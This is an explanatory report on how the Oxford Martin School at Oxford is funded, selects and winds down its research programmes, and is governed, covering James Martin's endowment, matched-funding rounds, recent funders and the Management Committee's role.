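# The Oxford Martin School: How Its Research Programmes Are Funded, Chosen and Governed

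## The founding gift, the endowment and later donors

The Oxford Martin School is a unit of the University of Oxford that funds research on large, long-term problems such as climate change, pandemics and the effects of new technology. It gives fixed-term funding to teams of academics who hold posts elsewhere in the university. It calls most of these projects programmes, though some older ones, such as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), were called institutes. James Martin (1933–2013), a British-born author and entrepreneur who made his fortune from books and consultancy on computing, founded the school in 2005 with a gift of $100 million. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Martin School* page says that it opened as the James Martin 21st Century School and took its present name in autumn 2010, after a second round of giving had enlarged it. *Ideas into Action*, the school's review of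 its first decade, reports that it had funded 45 teams with more than 500 academics by 2015.

### A school without a central base

Martin complained that university researchers had become too specialised, according to *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005). The school's own profile, *Dr James Martin*, says he worried that people with deep but narrow skills were losing the ability to think broadly enough for big questions. *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School* (Garner, 2005) reports that when Martin studied physics at Keble College, Oxford, from 1952 to 1956, tutors encouraged students to attend lectures outside their own subject. He thought students now spent all their time pursuing good grades in one subject. He also told Garner that the money went to Britain, although he had spent far more of his life in America, because he expected an American university to look for a technological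 solution and he wanted more than that.

Oxford's structure helps to explain the difficulty he faced. The university groups its academic departments and faculties into four divisions: humanities; social sciences; medical sciences; and mathematical, physical and life sciences. (The colleges are legally independent and stand outside the divisions.) Departments and faculties employ the researchers and administer their grants, which works well for projects that one discipline can handle but badly for those that need several. No single department would naturally employ all four directors of the Oxford Geoengineering Programme, for example, which studied deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* (2010) lists them as an engineer, an earth scientist, a professor of science and civilisation and a professor of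 practical ethics.

Martin's money therefore went to a body that would work across the departments and use people already in them. Grace Haydon, a university press officer, told Guinnessy that it was "a virtual school in a way", without much of a central physical base. In 2005, the plan was for a small full-time staff to commission research from leading figures in their fields, according to The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems*.

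Before the school was founded, Martin had promised Oxford £670,000 a year for an Institute for Science and Civilisation, a sum that Times Higher Education expected might pass £1 million a year within two decades. The university folded that institute's research into the new school. By Garner's account, the idea for the larger school came from a meeting in Bermuda between Martin and John Hood, who later became Oxford's vice-chancellor (its chief executive) and acted on it as soon as he arrived. Since October 2013 the school has occupied the renovated Old Indian Institute in the centre of Oxford, which has a lecture theatre and seminar rooms, but its research teams still work in offices and laboratories around the university.

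### How large the gift was, and what it yields

Most research funding pays for a fixed period of work, such as three years, and is then used up. The recipient of an endowment instead invests the capital and spends the returns, so the gift can pay for research year after year, but only a small share of its value is available annually. The Independent reported in 2005 that Martin's endowment, which it valued at £60 million, would bring the school about £3 million a year in perpetuity, or 5 per cent of the gift.

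The dollar figure for the founding gift is the most reliable. Guinnessy gave it as $100 million at the time, and the Oxford Martin School gave the same sum in 2010. The sterling figures vary with the date of conversion. Reports from 2005 agree on £60 million, the best-supported figure in pounds. Gibbs, writing for the environmental news site edie in March 2009, gave £71 million, and Philanthropy Impact's *Oxford University matched funding appeal raises $100m in a year* gave £66 million. Both converted the same dollar sum when the pound was worth fewer dollars.

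Some reports give a figure of £100 million, which is almost certainly a mistake for $100 million. Garner, who had reported £60 million in 2005, wrote in *Tycoon gives Oxford £36m to tackle threat of climate change* (2009) that Martin had spent £100 million on setting up the school. The number reappeared a year later in The Independent's *Computer tycoon’s $50m bequest secures Oxford research into sciences*. That article apparently confused pounds with dollars, since it has donors raising "£50m" to unlock a pledge that its opening sentence puts at $50 million. After Martin's death, the student newspaper Cherwell wrote that his donations to Oxford totalled well over £100 million. His two big gifts, $100 million in 2005 and $50 million in 2009–10, come to about £93 million at the rates newspapers used at the time. Either he gave a good deal more that attracted less notice, or Cherwell's figure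 reflects the same confusion of currencies.

The money is harder to trace after 2005, but the University of Oxford's *Financial Statements 2010/11* (2011) show it unusually clearly because the fund was large enough to need its own column. A linked charity, the James Martin 21st Century Foundation, held the capital. Its stated purpose was to finance the school, and the university included it among its permanent endowments.

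| James Martin Fund, year to 31 July 2011 | £ million |
|---|---|
| Value at start of year | 44.4 |
| Exchange-rate loss | −1.6 |
| Rise in market value of investments | +17.9 |
| Distributed in the year | −3.8 |
| Value at end of year | 56.9 |

The university put the fund's original cost, the capital paid into it, at £50.6 million, well short of £60 million. It gives no reason in the note to its accounts, but $100 million equals £50.6 million at about $1.98 to the pound, so a strong pound on the day the university booked the money could explain the gap. The school depends on the fund's returns, and in the summer of 2010 the fund stood 12 per cent below its original cost. A year later, after a 40 per cent rise in the value of its investments, it stood 12 per cent above.

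The £3.8 million distributed was 8.6 per cent of the fund's opening value and 6.7 per cent of its closing value, both above the 5 per cent implied in 2005. Neither figure should be taken as the fund's payout rate, because one year is not enough to establish a rule. The £3.8 million may also belong to an earlier year's grants, since the university paid those for 2010–11 in August 2011, just after the books closed.

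The endowment's income today cannot be estimated reliably because no current value or payout rate was found, but the old figures give a sense of scale. With £3.8 million a year, the school could have started three programmes at £1 million each and kept £800,000 for staff, events and premises, whereas the £3 million originally planned would have covered only the programmes. This was not much for a school that meant to work on the whole range of humanity's problems, which largely explains why Martin and the school sought money from others.

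### The matched-funding round of 2009–10

In March 2009, in the middle of the financial crisis, Martin pledged up to $50 million more in matched funding, on condition that other donors gave an equal sum. Each outside gift had to be at least $1 million, then worth about £710,000, and had to arrive before 12 March 2010. Ian Goldin, the school's director, told Garner that the match would double whatever a donor gave. The first offer, £800,000 for research into inner-city life, had already arrived when the newspapers reported the pledge.

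Goldin later told The Independent that he had not been optimistic, but the school received close to double the pledges it needed. Thirty donors gave the matching $50 million, at least $1 million each, as Newman reported in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* (2010). They included charities, companies, research bodies and individuals. The press named only two, the financiers George Soros and Adrian Beecroft, a former chief investment officer of the private equity firm Apax Partners.

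Martin's money could only match another donor's gift, so a team needed an outside donor before its project could compete for his half of the funding, however good the idea was. Beecroft's comment to The Independent that he was delighted "the project we offered funding for is going ahead" shows that the donor's offer came first. The school received more than 35 applications for matched funding and chose the 19 that it judged the best fit with its criteria. A success rate of about one in two is high for a research competition, but these applicants had already persuaded a donor to back them.

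The matching rules may have affected which subjects were chosen. Most of the winning programmes fitted Martin's aims: vaccine design, solar energy, tidal power, crop science, biodiversity and the economics of countries left behind by growth. A programme on computational cosmology was a less obvious fit. It proposed extending methods for handling enormous sets of astronomical data to oceanography, climate science and medicine. Beecroft, whose gift went to computing research, spoke of benefits to both astrophysics and climate science. The case for the work may well have been good, but the matching rules did not require anyone to consider whether it would have ranked near the top of a list of urgent global problems drawn up without donors.

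The two halves together made $100 million, or about £65 million at Newman's exchange rate. That is an average of $5.3 million (£3.4 million) for each of the 19 projects, half of it from Martin. The school did not publish the range in its newsletter. Under the rules, a project could have gone ahead on $2 million, made up of a minimum gift and its match. With 30 donors for 19 projects, some teams must have had more than one donor.

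The round roughly doubled the school's size, from fourteen units, including FHI, to twenty-nine. The school's summer 2010 newsletter marks fifteen programmes and institutes as new and lists new projects in four older ones, those on emerging infections, stem cells, migration and ageing. The endowment did not grow with the school. The university recorded no new capital in the James Martin Fund in 2010–11, the year after the round closed, which suggests that Martin's second gift was meant to be spent rather than added to the endowment, and that the money for the expansion would run out.

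By 2015 the school estimated that it had raised and invested £50 million in research programmes over ten years, and that this had helped its researchers to "leverage" a further £184 million from governments, research councils, companies and foundations. That is £3.68 from elsewhere for every pound from the school. *Ideas into Action* gives the ratio as 268 per cent, which is how much the outside money exceeds the school's own. The matching round alone came to more than £50 million, so the donors' half of it presumably counts towards the £184 million. The figure is good evidence that the school's teams could raise money, but weaker evidence that the school's support was the reason, since these were established Oxford academics and some would have won grants anyway.

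### Outside funders since 2020

The school still seeks outside money for new and existing programmes. Its *About Us* page names The Nature Conservancy (an American conservation charity), The Rockefeller Foundation and the bank Citi as active partners, but does not link any of them to specific research.

Citi's contribution is the easiest to trace. Its support for a research programme on automation and employment began in February 2015 with a joint report with the school, *Technology at Work*. The bank has since given a grant that the school calls generous for research on "Technology and Shared Prosperity", which pays for work in *The Oxford Martin Programme on Technological and Economic Change*. It also supports *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Future of Work*, which studies how technology changes companies and industries and why some places adapt better than others. The school does not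 give the size of either contribution in its descriptions of the partnership.

Partners are not always funders, and the school's announcements do not always make clear which ones are. When the school launched four programmes in October 2025, it described the one on forecasting technological change as "supported by Our World in Data", an online publisher of statistics on global problems (Oxford Martin School, 2025). That support could mean money, data or staff time. The programme on climate and child health is a partnership with Oxford Global Health, and its researchers work with UNICEF and the World Health Organization, among others. The school presents those agencies as collaborators and does not say that they pay for the research.

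The clearest recent figure is the £4,251,555 over four years that Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended in March 2025 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (Good Ventures, *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*, 2025). The initiative is part of the school and studies both the technical and policy sides of AI governance, according to its *About* page. Its leaders are Robert Trager, a specialist in international relations, and Michael Osborne, a specialist in machine learning. The grant pays for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics to do technical work that supports this research. It comes to about £1.06 million a year, more than a quarter of what Martin's endowment distributed in 2010–11.

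## How programmes are chosen, funded and brought to an end

The school chooses new programmes through an annual competition among Oxford academics. Winners receive up to £1 million each for no more than five years. Before they start, they have to explain how the work will continue without the school.

### From a two-page outline to an award

For the 2026 round, applicants submitted an expression of interest of at most two pages early in the year. They had to state the aim of the research, what was new about it and what effect it would have outside universities if it succeeded. They also had to explain why the school, rather than a traditional funder, should pay for the idea, and how the project would continue after the school's money ended.

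According to the Oxford Martin School's *Research funding* call for 2025, a typical outline contains a summary for non-specialists, a statement of the problem and a description of the research and its likely outputs. Applicants give only a rough budget, because at this stage the school wants to judge the idea, the approach and the people who would lead the work.

The Management Committee, a body of senior university officers, draws up a shortlist from the outlines. Shortlisted teams then write full proposals, including a timetable and staff details, by mid-May. The school aims to decide by the end of June so that research can begin in Michaelmas, Oxford's autumn term. Teams that miss the shortlist have written only two pages, though they may have started well before the deadline. For the 2027 round, which closes on 27 January, the university asks its law academics to declare their interest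 by 4 January and submit a first draft by 16 January.

An applicant's chance of success is hard to estimate. The best guide is *A Call for Expressions of Interest* (2018), a notice from TORCH, the university's humanities research centre. According to the notice, the school expected to invite about eight full proposals and fund three or four of them. That would be nearly half of the shortlist, but the notice did not estimate how many outlines would be rejected before that stage.

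The Oxford Martin School's *A novel recipe for intellectual innovation* (2012) mentioned "over 330 individual applications" in a round that chose six teams. The Oxford Times reported this as 330 applications, but the phrase could equally mean 330 people, many of them on the same bids. The six winning teams had more than 70 academics between them, so the two readings give very different odds. The announcement doesn't make clear which is right, which limits the figure's usefulness.

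### What the school pays for, and whom

The terms of the 2026 round still apply for 2027. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Opportunities for research funding* page, a programme can last two to five years and cost between £250,000 and £1 million. Each application needs at least two applicants from more than one department, and the school is especially keen on teams that cross Oxford's four divisions. The school does not pay for research outside the university.

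The budget normally covers 5 to 20 per cent of each applicant's working time, or about a day a month to a day a week. The school pays for this time because it wants programme directors to be fully involved in the research and to take part in the life of the school.

Every applicant must have a permanent contract with the university or one that lasts longer than the proposed programme. This makes a programme less likely to lose its leader halfway through, but it also prevents a junior researcher with two years left on a contract from leading a three-year programme.

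A £1 million programme that runs for five years has £200,000 a year. After paying for the directors' time, it can fund a small group of researchers but not a large laboratory. Most of the equipment and permanent staff therefore have to come from the directors' own departments.

### The four criteria

The school judges each outline on scale, excellence, impact and additionality. Each criterion rules out a different kind of project:

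- **Scale** requires a present-day challenge of global significance. A study of one city's traffic would fail unless its findings could help cities elsewhere.
- **Excellence** requires research of the highest international standard. This excludes work that is useful but routine, such as consultancy or the evaluation of a single charity's project.
- **Impact** requires a major benefit outside universities and a credible account of how it will come about. Research that only other specialists would use does not qualify.
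- **Additionality** requires something new, and a reason why this school should pay for it. A sensible next step in a line of research that a government research council already supports would fail.

Additionality is the most distinctive of the four, since most research funders ask for some version of the other three. Ella Adlen, then the school's research and programmes manager, explained in *The Oxford Martin School* (Adlen, 2019) that the school looks for ideas that other funders are unwilling or unable to consider, including ideas from groups of academics who have no record of working together. Such groups need help, she wrote, because conventional funders may invite proposals that cross disciplines but find them hard to review. She added that when these funders trim a budget, they often cut the posts that hold a mixed team together, such as a programme manager's.

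Some of these demands are hard to meet together. The school wants "high-risk high-reward" ideas, yet Jean-Charles Buffet, Adlen's successor, asked in the Oxford Martin School's *Call for high-risk, high-reward research ideas in 2024/25 funding round* (2024) for a "clear and feasible pathway" to results that people can use. A team can meet both requirements if the science is uncertain but the use is obvious. A new compound may not work as a drug, for example, but its use is clear if it does. Research whose uses are uncertain is at a disadvantage, even if it might prove more important.

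Additionality is also hard to reconcile with the question about what happens after the school's funding ends. An applicant has to argue that no ordinary funder would support the project today, but that somebody will in five years. Both can be true if the school's money produces early results that persuade a more cautious funder, and the model depends on this happening.

### The awards of October 2026

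On 7 October 2026 the Oxford Martin School announced four winners, with about £1 million each:

- The **Oxford Martin Programme on Safer Antifungals** starts from bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals that have acquired thousands of genes from microbes. Some of these genes let them make compounds that protect them against fungi. The researchers will investigate whether evolution has favoured compounds that attack fungi without harming animals, which could lead to safer treatments for crops and people.
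- The **Oxford Martin Programme on Geological Hydrogen** will study whether people can produce hydrogen by stimulating the natural underground reactions that create it. Fertiliser production needs hydrogen, and nearly all of the current supply comes from fossil fuels.
- The **Oxford Martin Programme on Immune Ageing** will collect data from healthy people of many ages to find out how the immune system changes over a lifetime, and why it changes differently in men and women. The team hopes that a person's "immune age" might one day help doctors to spot disease earlier.
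- The **Oxford Martin Electrification Accelerator** will ask why the move from fossil fuels to electricity is so slow in sectors where electric alternatives already exist, and which mixtures of policy, regulation and infrastructure would speed it up.

The antifungals programme shows how the criteria shape a proposal. A study of rotifer genetics for its own sake would probably fail on impact, but studying the same animals as a possible source of medicines is eligible. Both this programme and the one on hydrogen rest on scientific ideas that may be wrong, which fits the school's stated willingness to take risks. The case for the electrification programme is less obvious from outside, because governments and companies already fund much research on energy policy. The school did not publish its reasons for choosing any of the four, and it treats applications as confidential, so outsiders cannot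 compare the successful proposals with the rejected ones.

All four awards were at or near the maximum. The rules allow programmes with a quarter of that funding, but a team had little reason in this round to think that a smaller request would improve its chances.

The school ran a separate competition that year for one £1 million programme on generative AI. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Oxford Martin School funding call*, the school and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, would each pay half. OpenAI also offered credits for using its models, and the winner would receive funding for computing power. Outlines were due on 19 January 2026.

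On 25 November, the Oxford Martin School announced a programme on brain imaging before birth in *New Oxford Martin Programme explores how AI could help low-cost ultrasound*. The programme, which is supported by the same OpenAI initiative, is probably the competition's winner. The same fetal brain can look very different on different ultrasound machines. The researchers plan to use generative AI to distinguish real differences between babies from those caused by the equipment, so that doctors can rely more on cheap portable scanners. The competition had invited research on both the effects and the development of generative AI, and this programme mainly develops a medical use for it. As in the matched-funding round of 2009–10, an outside funder's interest helped determine which subject was funded.

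### How the rules have changed

| Call | Subject | Size and length of awards | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No set theme | £6.4 million shared by six teams | Innovative research across disciplines |
| 2017 | Four set topics | Up to £1 million, 2–5 years | Preference for teams able to find matching money |
| 2018 | UN Sustainable Development Goals | Up to £1 million, 2–5 years | At least 20% of each lead researcher's time |
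| 2024 and 2025 | No set theme | £100,000 to £1 million, 1–5 years | Teams usually from more than one department; ideally 20% of the lead director's time |
| 2026 and 2027 | No set theme | £250,000 to £1 million, 2–5 years | At least two applicants from more than one department; 5–20% of each applicant's time |

The school held its first themed competition in 2015, on the "global commons", and funded work on oceans, energy systems, and pandemics and antibiotic resistance. In 2017, according to TORCH, the school invited proposals on four topics: the ethics and rules of digital technology and AI, the move away from carbon, pandemics and diseases that pass from animals to people, and the future of Africa. In 2018 it asked for research on the connections between at least two of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending poverty and ending hunger. The 2019 theme was new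 technology and the barriers to its use.

Adlen defended such themes as deliberately broad prompts to encourage new thinking, and said the school did not use them to fill gaps in its portfolio. The school dropped them from the 2024 round. Buffet explained in the Oxford Martin School's *Funding applications open for solutions-focused research impacting future generations* (2023) that the school would now consider any project that addressed its mission. The change gives researchers more freedom but makes the committee's task harder, because it has to compare projects as different as a fungal treatment and a study of energy policy.

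The school has also come to put less emphasis on matching funds. It described the 2017 competition as "primarily a partnership scheme" and gave preference to teams that could show they were able to raise other funds, although it promised to help the winners do so. That preference was hard to reconcile with additionality, because an idea that no other funder will consider is unlikely to attract matching funds. In 2018 applicants only had to give details of any matching funds they had, and the calls for 2024 and 2025 do not ask for them.

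In 2012 the Oxford Martin School's fourth criterion was innovative research across disciplines. By 2015 the school had replaced this with a new criterion, additionality, which required that the work could not have gone ahead without the school's support. The rules on who could apply still called for mixed teams, and in 2026 they made it a condition, rather than the usual practice, that a team come from more than one department.

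The six winners in 2012 received an average of £1.07 million, and the maximum has been £1 million since at least 2017, so inflation has steadily reduced what a programme can buy. The minimum has risen, however, which rules out the one-year, £100,000 pilot projects that the school was willing to fund as recently as 2025.

### What happens when the money ends

Ian Goldin, the school's founding director, wrote in 2015 that the school acted as a "kickstarter" for experimental research, supporting teams while their ideas were new and then helping them find other backers. In 2019, Adlen reported that the school had founded more than 60 programmes and was still funding about 30 of them.

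The 2024 and 2025 calls set out no procedure for renewing a programme and mention no review partway through. Past cases suggest that a successful team could win funding again, but for a new project. The Institute for Emerging Infections, one of the school's first members, brought mathematicians and doctors together to study how viruses adapt to human hosts. Angela McLean, its co-director, described the further funding it received in 2012 as recognition of its success. She and Rodney Phillips had won that funding through the open competition, as one of the six awards, for a project on HIV and hepatitis C. The new project brought in more senior scientists and addressed a narrower question.

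Other teams outgrew the school's funding. The International Migration Institute began in 2005 with money from the school, which ten years later called it an independent research centre. It was independent of the school but not of Oxford, since it was based in the university's Department of International Development. The Plants for the 21st Century Institute, founded in 2010, had attracted 14 other funders by 2015. Its director, Liam Dolan, said the school's backing had helped to bring them in and given the institute "a sustainable future".

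A programme on economic modelling grew even more. It began in 2010 with money from James Martin and the Open Society Foundation, George Soros's grant-making organisation. Its early success helped the school win a larger award in 2012 from the Institute for New Economic Thinking in New York. This led to a new institute in Oxford, which by 2015 had six research programmes, more than 70 affiliated scholars and over a dozen other funders. The institute no longer depended on the original grant but kept the school's name.

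The school chose these examples for a report celebrating its first decade. It has not published a similar account of programmes that closed because nobody else would fund them. By 2019 it was no longer funding about 30 programmes. Some of them may well have closed for this reason, and leaving them out makes the school's record look better than it probably is.

### The case for and against short funding

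The strongest argument for ending support is that it frees money for new programmes. At £200,000 a year each, 19 programmes would have used up all of the £3.8 million that Martin's endowment paid out in 2010–11. If the school had promised to support its first 19 teams indefinitely, it could not have started a twentieth without new donors. By 2015 it had funded 45. Goldin made the same point when he wrote that older programmes' success in finding their own money left the school free to try new ideas.

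A fixed term also limits how much a funder can lose if a programme fails, which should make the funder more willing to back risky research. Vlatko Vedral, who won one of the 2012 awards, wanted to learn from living things how to design parts of a quantum computer. The project required physicists, biophysicists, materials scientists and computing specialists to work together, and Vedral called Martin's support "crucial" to making it possible.

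A small early grant can help researchers win much larger ones by funding the evidence that larger funders want to see. The Oxford Stem Cell Institute used the school's grants to collect preliminary data for bigger applications. The school reports that its initial £400,000 led to £60 million from elsewhere, or £150 for every pound. That ratio overstates the school's contribution, because the institute brought together 43 laboratories in 17 departments, many of which could surely have raised money on their own. The George Institute for Global Health is a similar case. Robyn Norton, one of its two principal directors, said that its Oxford team grew from two people to 25 after the school gave it seed funding in 2010. However, the institute was already established in Australia.

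The school's estimates of the total outside funding it has attracted also vary. Adlen wrote in 2019 that the school believed the figure was over £100 million, which is surprisingly cautious given that it had reported £184 million four years earlier.

The disadvantages of short-term funding fall mainly on people who do not appear in these accounts. Programme directors have university contracts that outlast the programme, but the school's rules do not guarantee the same for the researchers they hire with its money. A post that depends on a three-year award is secure for three years at most, so those researchers may reasonably start looking for other work before the programme ends, when they are needed to finish it. McLean, Dolan and Norton all led teams that found more money, so their praise for the model is weak evidence of what it is like to work on a programme that does not.

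Raising money also takes time away from research. Having 14 funders protected Dolan's plant institute against the loss of any one of them, but each probably required its own application and reports. The school helps its teams with fundraising, which should reduce this work, but it cannot remove the pressure to choose questions that the next funder will like. That pressure could defeat the purpose of the original award for a team chosen because conventional funders would not support it.

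Some research is also poorly suited to awards of two to five years. The immune ageing programme, for example, plans to build a dataset that would become more valuable if the team could follow the same people for decades, but someone would have to pay to maintain it after the award ends.

The greatest difficulty is that teams often have to return to the funders whose failings justified the school's support. Goldin wrote in 2015 that research councils and other grant-makers still struggled to support work across disciplines, as they had when he joined. Adlen saw some improvement by 2019, at least in funders' language, but thought their review methods had not caught up. A programme can avoid this problem if it has found a home in one department or a wealthy donor who cares about its subject. One that still depends on several departments working together is more exposed, and may first lose the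 funding for the programme manager who coordinates it.

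## Who governs the school and where it sits in the university

The director leads the school, but a committee of senior university officers controls its strategy and research funding. Neither is independent of the university, which appoints the director and employs nearly everyone on the committee's shortlists.

### The director

Ian Goldin led the school for ten years from 2006. To choose a successor, the university set up a panel under its vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson. The panel included the heads of Oxford's divisions and three outside advisers: the conservationist Julia Marton-Lefèvre, the astronomer Martin Rees and the economist Nicholas Stern. The panel chose Achim Steiner, who had run the United Nations Environment Programme since 2006 (Oxford Martin School, 2016).

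Steiner started on 1 September 2016 and left after nine months to lead the United Nations Development Programme. Steve Cowley, a physicist and the president of Corpus Christi College, Oxford, became acting director and kept his college post. John Beddington, the school's senior adviser, agreed to spend more time at the school so that Cowley could do both jobs, according to the Oxford Martin School (2017). Charles Godfray, a population biologist, took over on 1 February 2018 and was still director in October 2026.

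Before he became director, Godfray directed the school's programme on the future of food and helped to create its "Restatements", short summaries of the scientific evidence on disputed subjects (Oxford Martin School, 2018). He is still a lead researcher on both. The University of Oxford's *Register of Interests July 2026* (2026) also lists him as a member of Council, the university's main governing body. This gives the school a well-placed advocate, although nothing in the register suggests that the director automatically gets a seat.

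### The Management Committee

The Management Committee has "executive responsibility" for the school's overall strategy, as the Oxford Martin School puts it. This includes overseeing research funding and holding programmes to account for their academic work. The committee has seven members:

- Sarah Whatmore, professor of environment and public policy, who chairs it, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Professor Dame Sarah Whatmore* page
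- the pro-vice-chancellors (deputies to the vice-chancellor) for research and for innovation, posts that Patrick Grant and Constantin Coussios held in 2026, as a University of Oxford committee list shows
- the heads of the four divisions

Organisation charts from the University of Oxford (2024) show that everyone on this list except Whatmore reports directly to the vice-chancellor. A vice-chancellor who disliked the school's direction would therefore have many ways to change it. The endowment gives the school some protection, but it does not determine which research the school supports.

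The committee's chair used to head the Social Sciences Division as well. Roger Goodman held both positions until at least May 2017, and Whatmore held both in January 2018. By January 2024 Timothy Power was running the division, but Whatmore still chairs the committee. So the chair no longer manages departments that compete for the school's money, though Whatmore's academic background is in one of them, the School of Geography and the Environment.

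The director's position has changed too. Goldin and Beddington were both members in February 2015, when SourceWatch, an American wiki, copied the list from the school's website. The current list does not include the director. Godfray presumably attends and advises, but he does not appear to have a vote, which is appropriate because he also works on the school's programmes.

### The Advisory Council

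The Oxford Martin School set up its Advisory Council to apply international experience from many sectors to its strategy and research. The council has no stated decision-making power. Its members meet once a year in Oxford and help through other visits and events.

In 2015 it had 30 members, plus Goldin and Goodman, who belonged because of their offices. Andrew Hamilton, then vice-chancellor, was the chair. SourceWatch's copy of the list shows how widely the school had recruited:

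| Sector | Examples from the 2015 council |
|---|---|
| Business | The chief executives of Vodafone and the advertising group WPP; a co-founder of LinkedIn |
| Government | Nigeria's finance minister; a former president of Mexico |
| Universities | The economists Amartya Sen and Joseph Stiglitz; the president of Peking University |
| Environment | The heads of the International Union for Conservation of Nature and a French institute on sustainable development |

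The council had at least one member with ties to a donor, Lillian Martin, who was James Martin's widow. George Soros and Adrian Beecroft, the two donors the press named in the matched-funding round, were not members. The other 28 donors in that round are harder to check, so the council may have had more ties to donors than the public record shows.

Council members could have influence without a vote. Marton-Lefèvre, Rees and Stern were on the council in 2015 and advised on the choice of director a year later. Eight members also sat on the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations, a group of 19 public figures that produced a report in 2013 on short-term thinking in politics and business. The school said in a brochure soon afterwards that the report had been downloaded more than 800,000 times in four months. Few university research units could have brought such a group together, and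 being able to do so may be worth more to the school than the council's formal advice.

### A place in Social Sciences, but perhaps no seat

Oxford's August 2022 chart of its divisions lists the school among the 15 units of Social Sciences, alongside Economics, Law and the Saïd Business School. But the programmes it funds come from all four divisions.

The school may not have the same standing as the other units on the chart. Under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 17 of 2002* (2002), the heads of 14 "constituent units" sit on the Social Sciences Board, which governs the division. The rules for electing other members list 14 units, which are all those on the chart except the Oxford Martin School. The school's director therefore seems to have no automatic seat, although the board can co-opt up to four extra members.

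A seat on the divisional board would be useful to the school because the board oversees budgets, space and staffing across the division, reviews individual units and considers any plan to reorganise them before it goes to Council. Without a seat, the school has to rely on the head of Social Sciences, who is also responsible for 14 larger or more conventional units.

No published regulation appears to establish the school or define its powers. The best account of what the Management Committee is allowed to do is the short description on the school's website, and outsiders have no formal text to check the committee's decisions against.

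It is not unusual for senior officers to govern a school at Oxford. The Blavatnik School of Government, also part of Social Sciences, has a management board of division and department heads, chaired by the head of Social Sciences. The board supervises Blavatnik's senior staff, who are led by the dean and are responsible for strategy and the main decisions on resources. At the Oxford Martin School, by contrast, the committee itself is responsible for strategy. The school's director seems to have less formal authority than Blavatnik's dean, even if the committee follows the director's advice in practice.

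### Who vets the donors

A gift to the school is a gift to the university, so university rules apply. The University of Oxford's *Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding* (2009) regulation gives the central role in reviewing donations to a committee that includes five representatives of the divisions and up to two outsiders with business experience. Its chair must be an external member of Council or the head of a college.

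The committee writes the guidelines on which money Oxford may accept. Christ Church's *Ethical Gift Giving Policy* (2020), which adopted them for that college, describes them as combining specific criteria with more general principles. The committee also decides the cases that staff refer to it. It can reconsider a gift if damaging information about the donor emerges after the university has taken the money, and it can pass a case to Council for a final decision. The regulation does not require it to examine every gift, so most donations to the school probably never come before it.

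Donors can remain anonymous to the public, but Oxford's chief development officer must know who they are and find them acceptable. If the money comes through an intermediary, such as a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants), the committee's chair must also know and approve.

Council made this regulation in March 2009, the same month newspapers reported Martin's matched-funding pledge. It was therefore in place for the donors who matched his pledge, though not for the founding gift. It covers research funding as well as donations, so the guidelines should also apply to money such as OpenAI's half of the generative AI award.

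Donors who pass vetting are still subject to a separate rule limiting what they can control. Under the University of Oxford's *Oxford Donor Charter* (2024), the university keeps donors informed about appointments to academic posts that they pay for, but it nominates the candidates and runs the selection. Donors to the school have clearly influenced which subjects it studies, but the charter should stop them from choosing the academics who do the work.

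### One job, two lines of responsibility

The Oxford Martin School's money pays for research posts such as one advertised on its *Vacancies* page in September 2026. The post was for a senior researcher in AI safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model as it works). The researcher would investigate whether AI systems that keep learning after release retain their safety properties. The salary was £49,119 to £58,265.

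The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pays for the post, but the researcher's employer is the Department of Engineering Science, and applicants had to send questions to an engineering address. The initiative belongs to a school in the Social Sciences Division, while the department is in the Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences Division. The money may have come from Open Philanthropy, whose grant to the initiative pays for technical researchers of this kind.

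The initiative is larger than an ordinary programme and has its own outside funding, but the division of labour is much the same:

| Matter | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Choosing the research and paying for it | The school, through its Management Committee |
| Leading the research | Programme directors, who hold posts in their own departments |
| Employing researchers and administering grants | Usually the host department |
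| Day-to-day control of staffing, space and budgets | The host department, under its divisional board |

The host may influence a proposal even before the school sees it. The University of Oxford's Faculty of Law, for instance, sets an early deadline for drafts, which gives it time to raise problems with staffing or space.

This arrangement leaves the school without several powers that a department has. Its own rules and the university's regulations suggest that it cannot:

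- hire a researcher into another department, or extend that person's contract, without the department's agreement
- make a department provide offices or laboratories
- require a department to keep a programme going after the school's money has run out
- overrule a department that wants to stop hosting a team

The school's main power is over money. It can turn down a proposal or decline to fund a second project, and it could presumably stop paying a programme that broke its terms. This gives it a strong position at the start of a programme, but its position weakens later, when the department employs the staff and other funders may be paying most of the bills. The school calls its relationship with a programme a "partnership" and expects researchers to participate actively in its community, but it has no obvious way to make them do so. The host's powers later proved decisive for FHI, whose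 host was the Faculty of Philosophy.

In return, the school avoids much of an employer's work. It can support a chemist one year and a lawyer the next without building a laboratory or keeping a permanent post for either.

### Should division heads choose the programmes?

Four of the committee's seven members run divisions whose departments may host the winning programmes. Neither the school nor the university appears to have published an assessment of how well this arrangement works, so the arguments for and against it are inferences from its structure.

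The main advantage of having division heads help choose programmes is that it gives them a reason to sort out the programmes' problems. A programme needs space, staff and administrative help from departments that the school does not control, and the head of each division chairs the board that oversees its departments' budgets. Division heads also know things that an outside reviewer would not, such as whether a department is short of laboratory space or whether two proposed directors are likely to work well together. Their cooperation matters most for teams that cross divisions, because each team needs help from more than one division.

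The disadvantage is that division heads gain when their own division wins an award, which brings in up to £1 million and some credit for the departments involved. A head might favour those departments without intending to, or support a colleague's preferred project in the hope of getting support in return the next year. It could also be hard to find a supporter for ideas that would embarrass a powerful department or draw staff away from it.

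Judging by their subjects, two of the four October 2026 awards were mainly in the natural sciences, one was in medicine and one was in energy policy. None was obviously a humanities project, which counts slightly against the idea that the heads take turns, but four awards are too few to show a pattern.

Some safeguards exist. No single division head has a majority, the two pro-vice-chancellors have responsibilities across the whole university, and Oxford has a general policy on conflicts of interest. However, the register of interests mainly records outside roles, such as trusteeships, and a division head's loyalty to their own division is not an outside role. The school's call for proposals does not mention members withdrawing when the committee discusses a bid from their own division. A strict rule requiring withdrawal would be awkward, because a proposal involving all four divisions would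 leave only the chair and the two pro-vice-chancellors to judge it.

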